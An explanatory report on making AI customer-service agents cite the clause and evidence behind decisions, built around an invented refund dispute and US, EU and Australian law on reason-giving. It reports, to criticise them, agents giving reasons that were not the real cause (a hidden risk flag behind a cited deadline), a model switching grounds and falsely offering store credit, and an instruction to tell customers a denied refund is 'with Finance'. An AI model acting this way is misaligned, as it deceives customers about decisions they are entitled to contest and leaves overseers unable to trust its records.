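# Requiring AI agents to cite the rule and evidence behind a decision

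## What does it mean to tie a decision to the rule it cites?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act through other software as well as write replies. It can issue a payment, close an account or take down a post. Businesses have begun to let such agents settle customers' requests. Amazon Web Services added three capabilities to its customer-service agents, whose tasks include refunds, on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). A citation requirement obliges an agent to name the rule it applied in each decision and the facts that made the rule apply. Public authorities have long had duties of this kind, and online platforms in the European Union now do too. People who favour the requirement want the recipient of a refusal to be able to check and contest it, and they want the rule to govern what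 the agent does. However, an agent can cite a rule correctly and still have decided on some other basis.

Take an invented online store whose returns policy has three clauses on refunds:

- Clause 4.1 grants a refund on unopened goods returned within 30 days of delivery.
- Clause 4.2 lets the agent accept a late return if the store's own error caused the delay.
- Clause 4.3 lets the store refuse a refund "where the account shows misuse".

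A customer asks to return an unopened kettle 34 days after delivery. The store's log shows that she first wrote on day 28 and nobody answered. The agent refuses, citing clause 4.1 and the dates of delivery and request.

A clause is a single numbered provision of a policy, contract, regulation or statute, in a stated version. The triggering evidence consists of the recorded facts that the decider says satisfy the clause's conditions. In the refusal, those facts are the two dates. The ground is the clause and the triggering evidence together, as the decider states them at the time of the decision. The customer's unanswered message is in the log but is not part of the ground.

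A store that cites a clause to refuse one customer because day 34 is too late commits itself to refusing the next customer with the same facts. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) discusses an old observation about law that a person who gives a reason for a decision usually gives a rule or principle broader than the decision itself.

### Five questions about a cited ground

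1. Does the clause exist, and is it in force?
2. Does the record support each of its conditions?
3. Does it require, permit or forbid the outcome?
4. Did it influence the outcome?
5. Will a reviewer hold the decider to it on appeal?

The easiest thing to check is whether the cited clause exists, since a program can compare its number with the published policy. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models cite documents, likewise counts references to nonexistent documents among the errors that are relatively easy to spot. Checking whether the clause is in force takes more care. If the store cut its window from 60 days to 30 after the customer bought her kettle, the text the agent cites is real and current, but quite possibly the wrong one for her order. A decision record, the stored account of one decision, therefore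 needs the version of the clause and the time, as well as the outcome, the clause, the evidence and the decider.

Clause 4.1 requires that the goods are unopened, that the customer returns them, and that she does so within 30 days of delivery. A refund must meet all three conditions, but a refusal needs only one to fail, so the delivery and return dates are enough to justify refusing a late return. Missing evidence is harder to handle than adverse evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of failures in agents that use software tools, includes a request to backdate a subscription refund when proof of cancellation was unavailable. The agent, Claude Code, made both required look-ups, found no cancellation record and reported the request as blocked, when it should have reported the decision as deferred. It would have paid nothing in either case, but a customer told that the decision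 was deferred would know to look for proof of cancellation rather than contest a refusal.

To learn whether a clause requires, permits or forbids an outcome, one has to read the clauses around it too. Clause 4.1 provides for refunds inside the window but does not mention late returns, so the refusal follows only because nothing else in the policy obliges the store to pay. Under clause 4.2, if the store's silence caused the delay, the agent may either accept or refuse the return. It then has discretion, meaning authority to choose between outcomes that the rules all permit. If the silence did not cause the delay, perhaps because the customer could have posted the kettle on day 28 without waiting for a reply, the agent must refuse. The agent has to use judgment to decide whether the silence caused the delay, but it is not free to choose whichever answer it likes. The policy allows the refusal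 in both cases, and the citation does not show whether the agent considered clause 4.2 at all.

A clause's wording can also differ from what its writers meant. τ-bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, includes a retail policy that lets customers exchange a delivered item only for a different option of the same product, such as another size or colour. *PolicyBank* (2026) points out that this wording blocks a like-for-like replacement of a broken item, which the policy ought to allow, and that the gap caused agents to fail systematically on three of the tasks. An agent that refuses such a replacement gives the wrong answer even if it cites a real clause, states the facts correctly and follows the wording.

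Suppose the refund agent could also see a risk flag on the customer's account, which the store's software had set after four returns in a year. An engineer reruns the case without the flag, and the agent accepts the late return under clause 4.2. She then restores the flag and moves the request to day 20, well inside the window, and the agent still refuses. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one input, such as a fact or a clause, and checks whether the decision changes. The refusal that the customer received passes the first three questions, because it cites a clause in force, the record supports its facts, and the policy permits the outcome. It fails the fourth because, in the reruns, the flag decided the matter and the date made no difference.

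If the agent had granted the refund on day 20 despite the flag, then lateness would have given the agent a choice and the flag would have determined what it chose, so citing clause 4.1 would be accurate but incomplete.

A stated reason is faithful when it reflects what influenced the decision. Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page confirming it. If the model already knew the answer and only looked for a page that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A reader cannot tell this from the output, because a model that relied on the page would have cited the same one. Their experiments suggest that such citations are common.

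A hidden flag is also plausible. In a test case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handling a refund confirmed the customer's identity, then found an internal risk level of "critical", a watchlist flag and staff notes about past refunds. The agent took the policy to mean that these findings disqualified the customer, and that it should keep them confidential and mention a need for specialised review. A store may have good reason for such secrecy, since a detailed refusal can teach a fraudster what to avoid. But an agent that must hide the real reason still needs something presentable to write, so it may produce the equivalent of a cover story without any motive to deceive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) relays a warning from the researcher Lipton that accounts constructed after the event can mislead by attributing a decision to "a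 more acceptable feature". A refund agent, for example, could cite a missed deadline instead of a suspicion of fraud.

The difference harms the customer because her appeal will address the unanswered message instead of the flag. If the flag is a mistake, say because the store merged her account with a stranger's, nobody will look at it, and it will cause her next request to fail too.

A decision record can cite a rule that was not the one applied, and reading the record more closely would not expose this. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, separates four properties of a decision record: whether it has the right form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was right. Any check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. To establish that "the rule cited was the rule applied",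 an investigator needs evidence from outside the record, such as a second record written by a party that the decider does not control. If the decider is software, the investigator can also rerun the case.

On appeal, the customer produces her message of day 28, and the reviewer agrees that clause 4.2 could apply. The store then answers that the account shows misuse, under clause 4.3. If the reviewer accepts the switch, the store was never bound by the ground it first cited, and the customer has prepared the wrong case. US courts generally refuse to let government agencies change grounds this way. The switch need not be dishonest. If the flag drove the refusal, clause 4.3 is the real reason, given late, but if the flag played no part, clause 4.3 is a post hoc rationalization, a reason supplied after the decision that was not the reason for it. A reviewer who holds the store to clause 4.1,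 its original ground, rejects clause 4.3 in either case.

Clause 4.3 suits a late switch because the policy doesn't define "misuse". It is close to a catch-all clause such as "other violation of our terms", which is broad enough to fit almost any decision.

An agent can change its stated reason for a decision within a single conversation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro told a customer that returning an unwanted set of lights counted as a change-of-mind return, which ruled out a refund to the card, and offered store credit with a 10% bonus. When the customer persisted, the model replied that the lights were a final-sale item and that it could give neither a refund nor credit. Refusing the refund was consistent with the policy both times, but the offer of credit was false.

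An operator can also stop an agent from giving the customer any reason for a decision. In one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support agent has a standing instruction never to say that the company has denied a refund, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. The policy rules out the refund and nobody has sent Finance anything, so a customer who gets this reply doesn't know there is a refusal to appeal.

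### Justification and explanation

A justification gives reasons why a decision is acceptable under the rules, while an explanation describes what actually produced the decision. Computer scientists have used a similar distinction for years. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) notes that a justification shows why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe the process behind it.

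The sentence "we refused because the return was late" offers both a justification for the refusal and an explanation of why the agent refused. The justification is sound because the return was late and the policy allows the store to refuse late returns. But the agent would have refused an early return too, so the explanation is false. The justification still holds because it depends only on the dates and the wording of the policy, not on what led the agent to refuse.

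People, too, can make a decision for one reason when a different reason justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it but not her reason. The encyclopedia also recognises reasons that explain an act without having motivated anyone. The refund case needs only this kind of reason, because the flag changed the output whether or not a program can have motives.

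An explanation can also be true when the justification is bad. If the agent had written "refused because of a flag on your account", it would have given the real reason for the refusal, but probably not a good one, since four ordinary returns in a year hardly show misuse.

How much the explanation matters is disputed. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues from credit scoring that consumers need justifications. A rejected applicant might learn from a technical account that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, but would get no legal argument and little to act on. A justification sets out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. Górski adds that nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired. This is persuasive about what belongs in the letter to the customer, but less so as a reason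 to provide only a justification. The store can rerun its agent with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge, and a justification alone would not have revealed the flag.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues instead treat explanation as part of justification. For a conscientious judge, the difference seldom matters. They also argue that duties to give reasons work largely by pressing human decision-makers to take more care, since they must write an account afterwards. They doubt that an explanation attached to a machine's prediction can have that effect. Requiring an agent to find the relevant clause before it acts differs from the arrangement they criticise, but whether finding the clause changes the decision needs to be tested.

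Even a sound and faithful ground does not explain everything about a decision. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes explaining what influenced an outcome from explaining why the standards are just, how a person can correct or contest the result, and who approved and supervises it. Giving one of these explanations does not give the others. For example, citing clause 4.1 does not show whether 30 days is a fair window.

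### Refunds, moderation and benefits

The same five questions apply when a platform removes a post or a public office denies a benefit, but the setting affects who can answer them. A store writes its returns policy, within the limits of consumer law, and could tighten clause 4.1 next week. The customer usually stands to lose the price of the goods. They complain first to the store's staff, and may then be able to go to a card issuer or a small claims court.

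A platform writes most of the rules it enforces, although statutes determine which content is illegal. People whose content is removed can lose an audience or income, and their first appeal usually goes to the platform itself. European Union law requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content or account to send the user a statement of reasons. According to Brandes's summary of Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the statement must give the facts behind the restriction, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, any use of automated means, and the options for redress.

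Legislatures and government departments write the rules on benefits, so the local office that applies them cannot reword a clause to suit a case. A claimant may lose the money for rent or food, and appeals commonly go to a tribunal or hearing officer, then to a court. In the Dutch childcare benefits cases, Górski recounts, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families, and the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so". A duty to cite a clause would have attached a rule to each result, but would not by itself have revealed whether the rule or the risk score had singled out a family.

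## Why must officials state their grounds, and why can they not change them later?

In the refund case, the store first cited clause 4.1, the 30-day limit, then switched to clause 4.3, on misuse, when the customer appealed. American courts generally don't let government agencies switch grounds like this. Under a settled rule, they generally uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds it gave when it acted, even if a better ground was available.

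### What giving reasons achieves

An official who has to write down why she is refusing a claim may realize while writing that the facts do not support a refusal. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, notes that writing down reasons works best when officials know that others will examine them. It presumably helps little when an official decides first and looks for a reason afterwards.

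Reasons also make review possible. A tribunal that receives only the word "refused" must either hear the whole case again or accept the result on trust, and the claimant must guess which point to contest.

Some writers think that officials owe people reasons even when the reasons change nothing. Kochan quotes the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw, who says that an authority that gives no reasons treats the person under it as "a mere object of the law or political power".

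Finally, a reason commits the person who gives it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Giving Reasons* (1995), an article that Kochan cites on this point. Applied to the kettle, his argument runs as follows:

1. "The return was late" supports a refusal only if lateness counts against returns in general.
2. The reason therefore covers more than the decision does. The refusal concerns one kettle, but the reason covers every unopened item that a customer sends back after day 30.
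3. A store that gives the reason sincerely accepts that it counts in all of those cases.
4. When the next late return arrives, the store must refuse it too, or say what makes it different.

Schauer did not think the commitment was absolute. The store may change its mind, but it then has to say so, and the first customer can ask why the second got her money back.

A more specific reason commits the store more. "The account shows misuse" hardly commits it at all, because the store can decide next time what misuse means. If the store adds that the misuse consisted of four returns in a year, it has to refuse every customer with four returns in a year or explain why it didn't. So when the clause is vague, most of the commitment comes from the evidence that triggered the refusal.

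Commitment is also the main drawback of giving reasons. An official writes her reason with one case in front of her, but it then covers cases she has not imagined. Schauer also saw a loss of authority, since someone who explains an order invites argument about the explanation. The law does not always require reasons. Juries return verdicts without them, trial judges rule on objections in a word, and, as Kochan points out, Congress, the courts and for the most part the president have no legal duty to explain their decisions. A trial judge can plead lack of time, but that excuse isn't open to an AI agent, which can draft a reason with almost no time or effort. A badly framed reason from the agent would still commit the store in cases it had not imagined.

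### The duty in three legal systems

Federal agencies in the United States have a general duty to give reasons, but it is limited. Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make decisions, covers denials of written requests made in connection with an agency proceeding. The agency must promptly notify the person of the denial. The notice must include a brief statement of the grounds, unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. The section does not require the agency to cite a numbered provision or identify its evidence. If it applied to the store, a notice reading "your return was late" would probably be enough.

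Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration by the EU's own institutions and bodies, which includes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions. The EU's Court of Justice expects the reasons to be clear enough for the person concerned to see why the institution acted and for a court to review the decision. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the court added that an institution must in principle send its reasons with the decision, and cannot make up for omitting them by providing them once the case is in court.

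Australian law requires officials to say more about their evidence. When a federal statute requires an official to give written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 says the official must also state what she found on the factual questions that mattered, and point to the evidence behind each finding. The Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 lets people affected by many federal decisions request such a statement.

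Of the three rules, the Australian one comes closest to requiring a full ground, which includes the triggering evidence as well as the clause. It would also have helped the customer with the kettle. To support its finding that she wrote too late, the store would have had to refer to its log, and anyone who then read the log would have found her unanswered message of day 28.

### Holding an agency to its first ground

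The American rule against changing grounds comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943). A utility holding company needed approval for its reorganisation from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. While the SEC was considering the company's plans, its managers bought preferred shares that would have given them more than 10% of the common stock in the new company. The SEC approved the reorganisation only on condition that the managers give up those shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but its ground was that earlier court decisions on the duties of fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest, ruled out such purchases.

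The justices found no such rule in the earlier decisions. The SEC then defended its order on a different ground, arguing that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule against managers trading during one. The Court agreed that Congress had given the SEC broad powers to protect investors, but the SEC had not relied on its experience when it made the order. Its action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

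The managers still did not win their shares. The Court sent the case back to the SEC to reconsider, and in 1945 the SEC again refused to treat the managers like other shareholders. This time it based its decision on the statute and on conflicts of interest it had seen in other reorganisations. The managers objected that the first ruling barred a second refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 1947 and upheld the new order, holding that a legal error in the SEC's first decision did not entitle the managers to the opposite result.

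If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the higher court affirms it, because sending the case back would waste everyone's time. The Supreme Court explained in 1943 that agencies differ because Congress has given certain choices to them alone. A court that upheld an order on a ground the agency never adopted would be making the agency's choice for it. Murphy (2018), in *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, therefore describes the rule as covering actions that the law does not compel and that depend on the agency's judgment and discretion.

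That limit matters in the refund case. A reviewer can safely uphold a refusal that the policy requires. But if clause 4.2 applied, the agent may never have made the choice that the clause allows, and a reviewer who upheld the refusal would be guessing how the store would have chosen.

*Chenery* settled which reasons a court will consider, and *State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety, is the usual authority on how good those reasons must be. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It withdrew the requirement after learning that most carmakers planned to fit detachable belts, which it expected many people to detach. The Court replied that this justified, at most, no longer accepting detachable belts. The agency itself considered airbags effective, yet it had not written one sentence about requiring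 them alone. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered other reasons, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a hostile public. The Court refused to consider these because the agency had not given them.

The Court, quoting an older case, requires an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The safety agency had also claimed "substantial uncertainty" about whether people would use the belts. The Court accepted that uncertainty can justify a decision, but held that an agency must give its evidence, not just claim uncertainty. A store that writes only "misuse" also leaves out its evidence. The Court will still uphold a decision "of less than ideal clarity" if it can reasonably make out how the agency got there.

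By this standard the kettle refusal looks weak, even though the clause and dates it cites are correct. It mentions neither clause 4.2 of the returns policy nor the fact in the log that made that clause apply. The agency similarly ignored airbags, which were already one of the two options in the safety standard.

### Elaborating a reason and adding one

Agencies sometimes get a second chance to explain a decision, and a court then has to decide whether they are explaining their original reason more fully or giving a new one. The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in the *DACA Decision* (2020), formally *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. The DACA programme protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, and allowed them to work. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security,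 ended it on the sole ground that it was unlawful.

A district court found Duke's explanation inadequate and invited the department to give a fuller one. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and in June 2018 gave three reasons: the programme was unlawful; its legality was at least doubtful, so ending it would avoid litigation and maintain confidence in the law; and policy considerations favoured ending it, such as a preference for legislation and for deciding cases one by one.

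The Supreme Court held that an agency in this position can either elaborate on its original reason or make a new decision, for any reasons it likes, if it follows the procedures for new decisions. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so only the first of her reasons counted. The Court treated even doubts about the programme's legality as a new reason. An official who concludes that a programme is unlawful presumably has to act, while one who is merely unsure can leave it alone.

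The government argued that making the department issue a new decision would be "an idle and useless formality", because Nielsen had already written down the reasons. The majority answered that a new decision lets the people affected respond fully and in time. It also thought that the public can trust reasons more when an agency gives them as it acts, because they are less likely to be positions adopted for a lawsuit, and that late reasons leave challengers and courts chasing "a moving target". Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. According to Oyez's summary of the case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*, he thought that Nielsen's memorandum should have counted and that it explained the decision reasonably. He also argued that the rule restrains lawyers who invent reasons in court, not agencies. The majority replied that late reasons are a problem whether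 they come from lawyers or from the agency.

Duke's decision then failed on its original ground. She had to accept the attorney general's view that the programme was unlawful, but she could choose how to respond, and the Court found that she had not appreciated how much discretion she had.

If the store followed this rule, it could elaborate on clause 4.1 by producing the courier's receipt that proves the delivery date, but it could not add clause 4.3 without making a new decision. Other replies would be harder to classify. For example, the store might argue on appeal that its silence did not cause the delay, since the customer could have posted the kettle on day 28 without waiting for an answer. This defends the original conclusion, but it depends on a clause and a fact that the first notice left out. On the majority's reasoning, it is probably a new reason unless the decision record shows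 that the agent considered clause 4.2 at the time.

### When the stated ground was not the cause

None of the rulings described so far required proof that the stated ground was the official's actual reason, and courts usually avoid that inquiry. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the secretary of agriculture had set the rates that market agencies could charge at stockyards, and the agencies challenged them. The trial court let the agencies question him about how he had reached his conclusions, including how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the questioning was improper because courts and administrators should respect each other's independence.

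The Court recognized exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Judges may need testimony from officials who made no formal findings at the time. If the officials did make findings, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before obtaining their testimony.

Challengers managed this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019). The secretary of commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Court first reviewed this explanation in the ordinary way and found the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained".

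It then turned to evidence that courts seldom see, including more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, and there was no sign that voting rights had anything to do with it. His policy director, who did not know why Ross wanted the question, saw his job as finding "the best rationale". Staff approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice, but neither would request the question. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the attorney general. Its letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff, and it later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

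The Court concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back. In this report's terms, it accepted the justification but rejected the explanation. It kept the ruling narrow, saying that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones, and that political motives alone do not invalidate a policy. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He predicted that opponents of any important policy would now allege pretext and demand internal documents.

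Outside such unusual cases, courts hold an agency to the ground it stated at the time, without establishing that this ground caused the decision. An agency can therefore win on a sound ground that had little to do with its decision, and can lose if it gives its true reason only later. Australian law comes closer to requiring the true reason. In *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013), the High Court required a medical panel's statement of reasons to explain the path of reasoning by which the panel in fact reached its opinion. But a court reading such a statement usually has only the panel's word that it reasoned this way.

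Stating a reason other than the real one still serves some of the purposes of giving reasons. A store that refused one customer for lateness is still fully committed to treating the next late customer the same way, whatever its real motive was. A reviewer can still check whether the clause and the facts support the outcome. But a cover story shows the customer less respect, because the customer can't argue with the real reason. And if the agent finds its clause only after it has decided, writing the reason cannot have improved the decision.

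The census case also suggests how a reviewer might treat the hidden risk flag. In the reruns, the agent refused the kettle refund even on day 20, so lateness played no part and the stated ground resembles Ross's. If the agent had refused only when the return was both late and flagged, lateness would have been one reason among others, and a court following the 2019 ruling would probably have let the refusal stand. Proving the point against Ross took litigation and thousands of documents, whereas an engineer can rerun a refund agent in minutes. A store's software also lacks the independence that *Morgan* protects. Private reviewers could therefore investigate causes much more freely than courts do.

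### Objections to the rule

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in 1943 with two colleagues, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan, and the SEC had decided that people in their position should not make such a profit. Black wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court could make the SEC use more words, but he doubted this would make the agency's purpose any clearer. He feared that demands for detailed findings would trap agencies in "a quagmire of minutiae".

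He was partly right. The SEC made its first order in September 1941, and in 1947 the managers ended up with the same result, upheld in an opinion written by one of the 1943 dissenters. But the second order explained why the SEC thought trading during a reorganisation was dangerous even when nobody acts dishonestly. The managers could contest that explanation, and other companies could take it as a warning. Whether this was worth several years of litigation is debatable, and the burden recurs in other cases. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) reports that inadequate explanation remains one of the most common grounds on which courts reverse agencies and send cases back.

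Sending a decision back can also change the outcome, especially if time is short. After the census ruling, the government at first said it would go ahead without the citizenship question, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court Holds the Line on Truth over Pretext*. President Trump tried to revive the question, but the 2020 census did not include it.

The fullest criticism is *Chenery Unmasked*, in which the law professor Richard Murphy (2012) argues that the Court was wrong to make the rule categorical, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. Courts have responded by "cheating", he writes, which has left the law confused. He would openly replace the ban with a rule of reason, under which judges decide case by case whether to accept a late ground. *Chenery Unmasked* also quotes two respected appeal judges who had similar doubts. Henry Friendly had hoped to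 find a sure guide for deciding every case under the rule but came to doubt that one exists. Patricia Wald wrote that the first of the courts' demands on agencies' reasoning she would relax is the ban on new explanations from government lawyers, who may have a winning argument that the decision did not fully cover.

Murphy thinks judges created the rule against late reasons to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts, so judges may change it. Stack thinks the rule has a constitutional basis. He argues that Congress may give an agency the power to make binding decisions only if the agency states its grounds for using that power, and that the rule enforces this condition. His separate, practical defence is that the rule assures the public that the officials accountable for a decision, and not just their lawyers, have adopted the grounds for it.

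Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, propose a compromise. Agencies could defend their regulations with later justifications, as long as these rest on information that the agency exposed to public scrutiny while making the regulation. This seems a fair way to sort the store's late arguments too. The store could still argue that the customer could have posted the kettle on day 28, because she already knows the dates this claim relies on and can answer it at once. Even this relaxed rule would exclude the claim of misuse, because it depends on a flag that she has never seen.

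### What a private appeals process would need

*Chenery* binds government agencies, and no court applies it to a shop's decisions about returns. Any account of what a store or platform would need to copy it is an inference from the cases.

A citation requirement for AI agents would first have to prevent the stated grounds from changing. The agent would write the clause, its version and the evidence that triggered it into the decision record before the customer hears the outcome, and nobody could edit the entry afterwards. This matters more for an AI agent than for an official because an agent asked on appeal why it refused writes a new answer, which may contain a reason it never gave before. The reviewer should treat that as a late reason even though it comes from the same agent, because the objection to late reasons is their timing, whoever offers them.

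The process would also need a way to distinguish further support for the original grounds from new grounds. A workable test is whether the store relies on the same clause and the same facts. The store could add more proof of the delivery date, for example. If it cited a different clause, or a new fact that it said triggered the original clause, it would have to issue a new decision, with its own notice and right of appeal. This need not protect fraudsters, since a store that discovers abuse after its first refusal can still act on it by issuing a new decision.

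One of the Court's arguments does not apply to a store's reviewer. Judges decline to supply a better ground because Congress gave the choice to the agency, but the reviewer works for the business whose choice it is and may well have authority to make it. She could decide the kettle case afresh under clause 4.2, but she should not quietly uphold the agent's refusal on a ground that the customer has had no chance to answer.

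A store would also have to limit how many new decisions it can issue. The managers in *Chenery* had lawyers and a large shareholding at stake, while a customer seeking a refund for a kettle will probably give up after the second refusal. If the store can always refuse again on another ground, the rule does little for her except prolong the dispute. The store could allow itself one new decision within, say, 14 days, and pay the refund if it misses the deadline or the second ground also fails.

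Finally, the reviewer would need a version of the bad-faith exception. She would ordinarily judge the refusal on its stated ground. But if there were signs that the ground was contrived, such as the store citing a different clause each time the same customer complained, she should be entitled to see everything available to the agent. In the kettle case, she would then see the risk flag and could consider whether the store had merged two customers' accounts.

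## When must a benefits, credit or refund decision name its rule?

A person's right to see the rule behind a refusal depends on what she asked for. An American agency that cuts someone's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, has to cite the specific regulations that support the cut. A lender has to give its main reasons for refusing credit but doesn't have to cite a rule. A company in the European Union that leaves certain decisions to software has to explain how the software used the person's data. A shop generally doesn't have to give reasons for refusing a refund.

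### Benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. New York had offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court accepted that earlier hearings would cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. It gave more weight to the needs of eligible people, who may have nothing to live on while they wait.

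In *Goldberg*, the Court held that due process requires "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" for stopping welfare payments. Notice mattered because the recipients argued that officials had the facts wrong or had misapplied a rule. After the hearing, the decider may rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented there, and should state the reasons and indicate the evidence. This comes close to requiring a full citation of the rule and evidence, although the Court did not ask for a numbered provision or formal findings. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are stopped, but *Goldberg* still governs welfare.

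The Medicaid notice rule, 42 CFR 431.210, does ask for the provision. eCFR's *Content of notice*, the federal government's running text of the rule as of August 2026, lists what an agency must tell a person before it acts:

- what it intends to do, and when
- the specific reasons
- the specific regulations that support the action, or the change in law that requires it
- how to get a hearing, and when benefits continue in the meantime

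A Medicaid agency must normally send this notice at least 10 days before it acts. If it has facts indicating probable fraud, it may shorten the period to five days, but it must still give its reasons. A store that cites clause 4.1 without disclosing the risk flag behind its decision tells the customer less than a Medicaid agency must tell someone it suspects of fraud.

### A budget that came out of a formula

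Idaho runs a Medicaid programme that pays for home-based services for adults with developmental disabilities. It had 3,288 participants in July 2013. The state calculates each participant's yearly budget by entering the results of several assessments into a statistical model called the Budget Tool. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho, describes how the state revised the model in July 2011. The state changed the weights on the variables and dropped some of them, including whether the person needed help with mobility. The constant in the formula fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75.

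Many budgets fell that autumn. Each participant received a notice listing the new figure and its sources (an inventory of needs and a review of the file) but not the reason it was lower, and twelve participants sued.

Due process requires an agency to give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The state argued that calculating a budget takes nothing away, because any cut in services comes later and the participant can appeal. The Ninth Circuit replied that the budget in practice capped the services a person could receive, and that people need the notice to prepare an appeal. The court also found that the notices probably broke the Medicaid rule.

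Citing a regulation would have helped very little. Under Idaho's regulation, the state sets each budget according to an individual measurement of the person's abilities, limitations and medical needs. That clause was in force, but it supports a budget of $20,000 as well as one of $60,000. A clause that leaves the decision to a formula works much like a catch-all clause, even if the citation gives its exact number.

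In 2012 the state proposed a notice with the budget calculation and the inventory of needs attached. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected this too, because a participant still could not learn why the budget had changed. The court later said that participants in this position could not effectively challenge the reduction.

A useful notice would have had to compare two years. For example, if a hypothetical participant's budget fell from $60,000 to $42,000, the state could run last year's assessment through this year's formula. If the result were $45,000, the new formula would account for $15,000 of the cut and the change in her assessed needs for $3,000. She would dispute the $3,000 with medical evidence. Her condition has no bearing on the other $15,000, so to dispute that she would have to challenge the formula.

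Participants eventually challenged the formula. The state at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants. The district court struck the formula down in March 2016. Such challenges can be slow, and in 2023 the court was still dealing with plans it had ordered to fix the problems, according to its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023).

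An injunction restored the old budgets until the state could produce an adequate notice. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* valued this at about $30 million a year for a class of about 4,000 people. The injunction did not compensate anyone for services already lost, because federal courts generally cannot order a state to pay for past breaches. Part of the legal basis has become less certain, though the constitutional claim does not depend on the Medicaid Act. The Ninth Circuit only assumed that individuals may sue to enforce the act's hearing provision, and the U.S. Supreme Court made suits under the act harder in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025).

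### Credit

American lenders must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation and publishes its notification rule, with official commentary, as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender that turns down a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must either give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them within 60 days.

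A lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. It breaks the law if it cites only its internal standards or policies, or says only that the applicant's score was too low. The Medicaid rule is almost the opposite, since it requires the agency to cite the regulation.

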